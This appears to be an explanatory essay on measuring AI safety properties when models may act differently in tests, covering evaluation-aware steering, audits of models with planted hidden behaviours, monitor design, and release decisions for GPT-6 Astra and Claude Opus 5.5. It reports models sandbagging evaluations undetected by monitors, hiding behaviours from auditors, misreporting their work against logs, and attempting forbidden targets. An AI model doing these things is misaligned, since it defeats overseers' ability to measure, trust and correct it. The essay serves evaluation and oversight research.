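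Researchers can check the method directly on a model with a known reaction to tests. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a model on documents describing it as a system that adds type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. A steering vector made the model act as if deployed, even during a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used another model with a similar planted behavior and found that prompts changed the behavior more than vectors did. A line in the system prompt denying that the scenario was an evaluation almost eliminated the behavior. A line stating that the model was deployed had much less effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still face a test.

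These results show that steering can work when a model's reaction to tests is as harmless and easy to measure as a type hint, but not that the same vector would affect only awareness in a model whose reaction involves its ethics.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test a whole method of investigation in the same way, by planting a property in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. An audit's *hit rate*, or sensitivity, is the share of models that have the property in which the audit finds it. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of models that lack the property in which the audit reports it.

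In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The researchers instilled the behaviours using either example conversations or invented documents describing the model. Because many versions readily confessed when asked, they trained all of them not to, either on non-confessing answers alone or with an added penalty for confessing.

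An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. This happened in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. That tool used a second model to write many different text openings, which the audited model then continued outside the chat format.

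Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On versions trained on documents, the text-completion tool found the behaviour more than 80% of the time, perhaps because those versions had learned from the same kind of text. On versions trained on conversations and then penalised for confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22%. A single overall hit rate is therefore weak evidence about a model whose training history differs from all of these.

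More tools sometimes made the audit worse. Steering the models towards honesty reduced the success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to problems they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. The agent also misread good evidence. One model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and transcript summaries described this directly, but the agent took it for sycophancy.

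These are all hit rates, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. The agent must give ten guesses, so it would list ten problems even for a clean model, and some hits may come from guessing common faults such as flattery. Running the same audit on unmodified models and counting how often each behaviour appears in the guesses would give a false-alarm rate. That rate would need careful interpretation, because Sheshadri and colleagues note that the original Llama has quirks of its own.

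Suppose the agent could also answer "nothing found" and that it raised false alarms on 10% of clean models. With a hit rate of 58%, finding nothing would multiply the odds of a hidden behaviour by 0.42/0.90, or about 0.47. With a hit rate of 22%, it would multiply them by 0.87. An unsuccessful audit of the hardest kind of model would therefore barely change the evaluator's estimate.

Natural cases could well be harder than these. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activations, whereas a behaviour that develops over a long training run may leave more diffuse traces. But they also trained their models not to confess, and a model with a natural fault may have had no such training and may admit the fault when asked. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might also find more. Nobody knows which training method best resembles how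 a frontier model would acquire a hidden behaviour, so the researchers recommend testing audit tools on models trained in many different ways.

### Thousands of explanations of one small network

Looking inside a model can separate candidates that behave identically. *Mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to work out a network's internal procedure, would ideally show whether a model refuses a request because the request is harmful or because it looks like a test. But having all the weights doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

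Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough to search exhaustively for explanations.

They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR after everything else is removed, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then assigned each neuron in a circuit a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fit its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid assignments each, or 45,543 in total.

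Starting from the procedure didn't give a unique answer either. There are several ways to compute XOR, for example "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues took two such procedures and searched for neurons that correspond to the steps. They counted a match only if the procedure and the network always gave the same output after they changed a step and made the corresponding change to the neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both procedures.

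Most of these explanations contradict each other. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, even with the largest circuits left out. No network had exactly one explanation, and preferring the simplest didn't narrow them to one.

The networks had fewer explanations when they learned several logical functions at once, at least up to four. Language models may therefore have fewer explanations too, since they use the same neurons for many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

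Steering vectors aren't unique either. Suppose that later layers respond to a change v in the activations in proportion to Jv, where J is a matrix that describes their sensitivity. If another vector u has Ju = 0, then v + u has exactly the same effect as v. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, tested several models and found that steering vectors kept 95–100% of their effect after a perturbation at right angles to the original vector was added. The paper also proves that observing a vector's effects through a single layer isn't enough to identify it. Extra assumptions can restore identifiability, such as that the true vector has few non-zero entries. Requiring the vector to work in several settings or to agree across layers can also restore it.

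So a vector can change behaviour as an "awareness" vector should without being the direction the model uses for awareness. An evaluator who only wants to reduce refusals in a known setting can use any vector with the right effect. She needs more evidence if she wants to monitor a model in new settings, because v and v + u can give different readings even when they have the same effect on behaviour.

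### Reading a property without the full mechanism

A property can be identifiable even when the explanation isn't, just as the product cw was identifiable when c and w were not. In every perfect explanation of the XOR network, the network uses both inputs, because no function of one input can compute XOR. We can therefore tell that the network doesn't ignore its second input without choosing among the 45,543 circuit explanations.

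Similarly, an evaluator can find out whether a language model's activations distinguish test prompts from real ones without understanding how the model uses that distinction. She trains a probe on some prompts and checks it on new ones. If it sorts them much better than chance, the activations contain the information, no matter which of many possible directions the probe reads. The test and real prompts should match in topic, length and format, or the probe may detect only those differences. Mahran proves that a probe's failure shows the information is absent only if the probe discarded nothing from the activations. Ordinary probes reduce thousands of numbers to one or two, so their failure doesn't show that the information is absent.

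Even relevant information in a network may have no effect on its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) urges caution about what follows from finding such information, and treats steering as a check on whether it matters. Anthropic ran 100 staged temptations ten times each on the earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. Among the runs in which the model never mentioned a test, the features associated with tests predicted which would contain misaligned actions only slightly better than chance. These features therefore probably affect behaviour even without steering, but they account for only a small part of it.

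### When another monitor helps

Developers often use several observers at once, such as a grader for outputs, a monitor for written reasoning and a probe. According to Mahran, adding an observer lets the group tell more inputs apart if and only if the new observer separates at least one pair of inputs that no existing observer separates.

In his example with 20 possible solutions, the judge who reads only the final answer sorts them into ten pairs. Adding a monitor that checks whether the answer is even changes nothing, because the final answer already shows that. A monitor that checks only the reasoning splits every pair, so the judge and this monitor together distinguish all 20 solutions. On its own, this monitor could only sort the solutions into valid and flawed, so a monitor can be much cruder than the existing judge and still add a great deal of information.

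The condition also explains why logging attempts was useful in the running example. A completion check gives the same result whether the model tried and failed or didn't try. A log of attempts separates the two cases, but a second completion check would not, even if it were perfect.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the evaluators came largely from the same model family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. If three monitors all overlook the same kind of harmful action, their agreement that no such action occurred is no better evidence than one monitor's verdict. Before relying on a new monitor, a developer could test it on cases the existing monitors are known to have missed.

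Mahran's condition leaves out the random mistakes that real monitors also make. A second monitor with the same blind spots can still help average out these random mistakes, but it can't correct mistakes that both monitors make every time.

A monitor also adds less if the model can control the monitor's input. For example, an agent might write a report of its work while the operating system logs the files it opened. If the agent controls its report but cannot alter the log, and someone compares the two, a false report will go undetected only if it is consistent with the log. Mahran proves more generally that a model controlling one source can hide only differences that no other source reveals. The agent could hide why it opened a customer's file, which the log doesn't record, but not that it opened the file. If it could also edit the log, or if nobody compared the log with the report, it could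 hide the opening too.

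## From uncertain properties to safety claims and decisions

Even after elicitation, steering and audits, an evaluator often has a range for the target property instead of a single value. How much that matters depends on what she wants to claim. One success proves that a model can write a working exploit, but to claim that the model causes harm in fewer than 1% of customers' tasks, she needs the whole range to lie below 1%.

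### Which claims survive

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims by what happens to them when a model behaves differently in tests and in deployment. They use the Evaluation Differential, the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in deployment.

| Type | Typical claim | When it applies | What the evaluator can still say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | The model can do X, or the deployment rate is at most the test rate | The test produced X, or the evaluator has evidence that tests bring out the behaviour at least as often as deployment does | The claim stands under those conditions |
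| Degraded | The model does X in 5% of deployment tasks | The differential is not negligible | A range, or a limit on one side if she knows the direction |
| Inverted | The deployment rate is below some limit | The differential is large enough to carry the deployment rate past the limit | The claim holds only in tests |
| Undetermined | Any | Nobody can estimate the differential well enough | The claim is weakened until a specified kind of evidence arrives |

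A claim that the deployment rate is at most τ is false when the differential is below the test rate minus τ. In the scheming example, the test rate is 5% and τ is 10%, so the claim is false for any differential below −5 percentage points. The assumed differential of −20 points would put the deployment rate at 25%.

In practice, evaluators rarely have an exact figure like −20. Suppose an evaluator knows only that testing reduces the scheming rate by between 0 and 20 percentage points. The deployment rate is then between 5% and 25%, so she can neither support the 10% claim nor reject it. But she can say that the claim holds if testing reduces the rate by at most 5 points, and the next experimenter can use that threshold to decide how precisely to measure the differential.

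Vishwarupe and colleagues apply the types to published cases. They classify Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score as stable when it is a claim about what the model did in the test, and degraded when it is a claim about the model's web research in general. They call the claim about destructive coding a "candidate" for inversion because Claude's activations suggested that it recognised 16% of those tests. "Undetermined" would fit their own definition better, since recognising a test is not evidence that the test suppressed anything. The anti-scheming experiment by OpenAI and Apollo does contain evidence of suppression, but no limit has been published to compare the rate with.

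### Deciding when the range includes both answers

In the coverage example, tests cover 90% of deployment, and the harm rate could be anywhere from 0.09% to 10.09%. Suppose, for illustration, that deploying the model is worth 1 − 15h, where h is the harm rate, and holding it back is worth 0. Deployment breaks even at a harm rate of 1/15, or about 6.7%, which is inside the range.

| True harm rate | Value of deploying | Value of holding back | Regret if she deploys | Regret if she holds back |
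|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 10.09% | −0.51 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |

Under the worst-case rule, the developer chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Deploying could lead to a loss of 0.51 and holding back leads to no loss, so the developer holds back.

*Regret* is the difference between what she gets and what she would have got if she had known the true rate. The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. That regret is 0.51 for deploying and 0.99 for holding back, so under this rule she deploys.

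A Bayesian developer would deploy if her expected harm rate were below 6.7%. When there are two options and the payoff falls linearly with the harm rate, minimax regret gives the same decision as setting that expected rate to the midpoint of the range, here 5.09%. Minimax regret is no more neutral than any other way of picking a number from the range.

The disagreement also depends on the penalty, which is 15 here. Under both rules, the developer deploys if the penalty is below about 9.9 and holds back if it is above about 19.6. A developer who can't justify an exact penalty may still be able to justify a claim that it is well outside that range.

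Both rules use a range that depends on the assumption that the model behaves in a test as it would in the corresponding real situation. Without that assumption, the harm rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The maximum regret would then be 14 for deploying and 1 for holding back, so holding back would be the minimax regret choice too.

Releasing the model to only some customers is a third option. If harm and benefit both grow in proportion to the number of customers, releasing it to 66% of them limits the regret to 0.34 whatever the true rate is. A partial release also produces evidence from real use. It isn't possible with published weights, because access to them can't be limited to a fraction of users.

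Kaur starts instead from the losses caused by wrong decisions. Let L be the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. The developer should deploy only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to L. If L is 100 and the developer starts from even odds, her tests must shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 100. If the worrying harm rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is half that, 915 independent prompts without harm are enough. If the worrying rate is 0.01% and the acceptable rate is again half, she needs 92,097. If each test result has the same probability under both hypotheses, no number of prompts is enough, and she should deploy only if she was already 99% sure that the model was safe.

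### "Cannot rule out" decisions at OpenAI

In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide how to handle GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, before it had finished testing the model. OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, its Preparedness Framework, include a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

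On 7 August, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all agentic use of Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

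OpenAI based this decision on the upper end of the range for Astra's ability. It did not have to assume that its tests had brought out everything the model could do, since poor elicitation would only have made Astra look weaker than it was. Anthropic had reasoned similarly in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help with weapons.

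Taken literally, though, "cannot rule out" would apply to almost every model, because no test of behaviour can exclude a well-hidden ability. OpenAI had assessed Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower level, High. In effect, this ruled out Critical for Sol, which required assuming that Sol's results were close to the best it could do. Applying the phrase therefore requires a standard for how plausible a high ability must be before OpenAI acts on it. For Astra, strong benchmark results and experts' assessments met that standard.

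By 1 September the lower end of the range had passed the threshold too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. Because the answers might have been in the training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a protected browser and gained full control of a protected operating system.

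These are existence claims, so they are stable. A working exploit still works even if the model knew it was being tested. The remaining step is to generalize from the systems in OpenAI's examples to the "many" in the definition, and a mistake there would lead only to unnecessary caution.

To release Astra, OpenAI needed the opposite kind of claim, that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. It also took the hardest tasks from an evaluation in which its agents had earlier broken into another company's systems, and used them to test whether a model would try to reach forbidden targets. Sol tried in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

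OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of tests, so a reader can't use the rule of three to turn this zero into an upper limit on the rate. Applying such a limit to deployment would also require assuming that Astra did not recognise the traps. In addition to running these tests, OpenAI restricted access to the most advanced cyber capabilities and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions.

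OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Six days later, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh that absence against the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. In Vishwarupe and colleagues' terms, this addition turns a claim about deployment into a degraded claim.

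The card also reports that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it. The Critical designation rests on Astra's successes, so this doesn't affect it. But it would matter a great deal if OpenAI used poor scores to conclude that a later model of this kind was below the threshold.

### Anthropic's thresholds for Claude Opus 5.5

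In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones.

Treating Opus 5.5 as CB-1 is the cautious choice, and Anthropic applies the same expanded biological safeguards to it as to Claude Fable 5.1. Ruling out CB-2 is the less cautious choice. Anthropic did so on the grounds that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 out of CB-2. Those weaknesses limit how well Opus 5.5 could replace scarce human experts.

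This conclusion is based on what the model did badly, so it depends on the assumptions that Opus 5.5 was doing its best and that better elicitation would not remove the weaknesses. It also depends on the earlier judgement about Mythos 5.1 being right. All of this may well be true. But if Anthropic had asked whether it could *rule out* CB-2, as OpenAI asked about Critical, the same evidence could have led to a different decision.

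The card's judgement on AI research is easier to check because Anthropic can observe the target property, or something close to it, within the company. Anthropic says that its internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development.

The card repeats Anthropic's overall assessment that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low". Anthropic argues for this assessment in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), claiming that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the expected harm from misalignment limited to certain contexts is low. It also claims that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.

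This structure makes good use of an identifiable combination. If catastrophic harm requires both a harmful disposition and the ability to act on it unnoticed, Anthropic can bound the harm by bounding the ability, even if tests cannot determine the disposition. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the claim about covert capabilities, which is itself a claim of inability. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models' covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes.

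Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model before release. It also says that Anthropic's alignment tests now include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but still have limits. More varied tests make it harder for a model to recognise all of them from a single cue, but they don't measure the differential.

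A developer can sometimes make an uncertain property irrelevant to the decision. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. Each report would meet the standard that Anthropic's policy sets for models past a threshold in AI research, whether or not the model had crossed it. Anthropic did this to avoid relying on difficult and subjective assessments.

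### How much confidence a safety case can claim

A safety case usually ends in a yes-or-no statement, for example that deploying a system does not pose unacceptable risk. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to attach probabilities to such an argument but concluded that trying to do so can improve the argument. To reach 95% confidence overall, they require about 99.3% confidence in each of seven parts. This is enough even if the parts aren't independent, because a 0.7% doubt about each part adds up to at most 4.9% overall.

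Now suppose that one of the seven parts is the assumption that the model did not hold back in its tests, and that reasonable people put its probability anywhere from 50% to 99.3%. If the parts are independent, confidence in the conclusion ranges from 48% to 95%. Perfect evidence for the other six parts would raise the lower figure only to 50%. A safety case should therefore report the range and name the part that makes it so wide, because a single number would hide this uncertainty.

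Combining evidence can also create too much confidence when the pieces share a blind spot. Anthropic's report claims that severe misalignment across all situations is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It supports this with four weaker claims, each rated "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", about earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training process and the alignment assessment. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence from earlier models puts the chance of such misalignment at 20% and each of the other three lines of evidence halves the odds. If the three are independent, the chance falls to 3%. If one shared blind spot would have made all three look the same, only one halving counts, and the chance is 11%.

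Kaur suggests checking whether a safety case claims more confidence than its evidence could jointly provide, which would make it unsound. This check is possible because each piece of evidence can shift the odds by at most a calculable amount. For example, a clean record worth 3.8 bits takes even odds to about 93%, while 99% would need 6.6 bits. Any confidence beyond 93% would have to come from the prior or from other evidence. Kaur isn't sure that the idea will work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

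### The costs of caution and of false precision

Acting on the upper end of a range can block useful work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but still blocked work such as virology and toxicology. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin on cyber requests while it works on the same problem. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including defensive security work and some tasks with no apparent connection to security.

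A strict worst-case rule would also make testing pointless. If tests can never rule out a hidden ability, and a developer had to assume the worst about everything her tests did not settle, good results would never change her decision.

A point estimate has the opposite problem, because it hides the uncertainty left by incomplete testing. In the coverage example, a developer who reports a harm rate of 0.1% gives the same figure as one whose tests covered every situation, although her system's true rate could be a hundred times higher.

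Even an accurate rate can mislead if it describes the wrong quantity. Yu and colleagues recommend multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of requests for sexual content in one benchmark, so it failed about seven times as often on the second kind. But requests for sexual content made up 5.93% of real queries in their data and self-harm requests 0.05%. By their formula, the failures on sexual content are about 800 times as common in use. (Their own table prints a smaller figure for sexual content, which doesn't match the formula.)

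Developers are likely to notice restrictions that are too tight sooner than ones that are too loose. Biologists whose work a filter blocks will complain, and the developer can loosen the filter within weeks. An ability that a model hid in testing may not come to light until someone uses it. This favours starting with tight restrictions, as long as the developer relaxes them when the evidence allows.

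### What a report should state

Publications often leave out information readers need to judge a claim. Only 34% of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed list the risks they do not cover. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Qin and Tong tried to reconstruct published claims from 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a large public collection, and had to stop in 110 cases because some necessary evidence was missing.

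Vishwarupe and colleagues propose printing the original claim next to the restricted one, with the reason for the restriction. This makes it harder for a developer to quietly reword a claim until it passes. They also want independent auditors to help define what counts as deployment, because a developer who defines it alone can choose a definition under which her model does well. So far they have applied their procedure only to incidents that companies had already published.

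The target property has to be specific. Opus 5.5 got the best result of any Claude model so far in Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. But when tested as a coding and computer-use agent, without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. If the developer described it only as "safer than its predecessor", a reader would not know which of these properties the developer meant.

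For the coverage example, with 10 harmful actions in 10,000 tests and a limit of 1%, a full statement could look like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Target property | Share of customers' tasks in which this version of the model, with its production safeguards, does something harmful |
| Assumptions | The tests cover 90% of customers' situations, the model behaves in a test as it would in the real situation, and the grader makes no mistakes |
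| Range with unlimited tests of the same kind | 0.09% to 10.09% |
| Range including sampling error | About 0.05% to 10.15%, with 95% confidence |
| Conclusion | The tests do not establish that the rate is below 1% |
| Result that would change it | No harmful action in 35 tasks drawn at random from the situations the tests left out |

Thirty-five tasks without a harmful action would put the harm rate in those situations below about 8%, and the upper end of the overall range just under 1%. A single harmful action would leave that upper end above 1%. The developer should write the last row before she runs the tasks, so that she can't adjust the standard to the result.

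If she can't defend the assumption that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers, the range in the table is wrong and the 35 tasks won't establish the limit. She would first need to compare how the model behaves in her tests and in matched tasks that it can't distinguish from a customer's.
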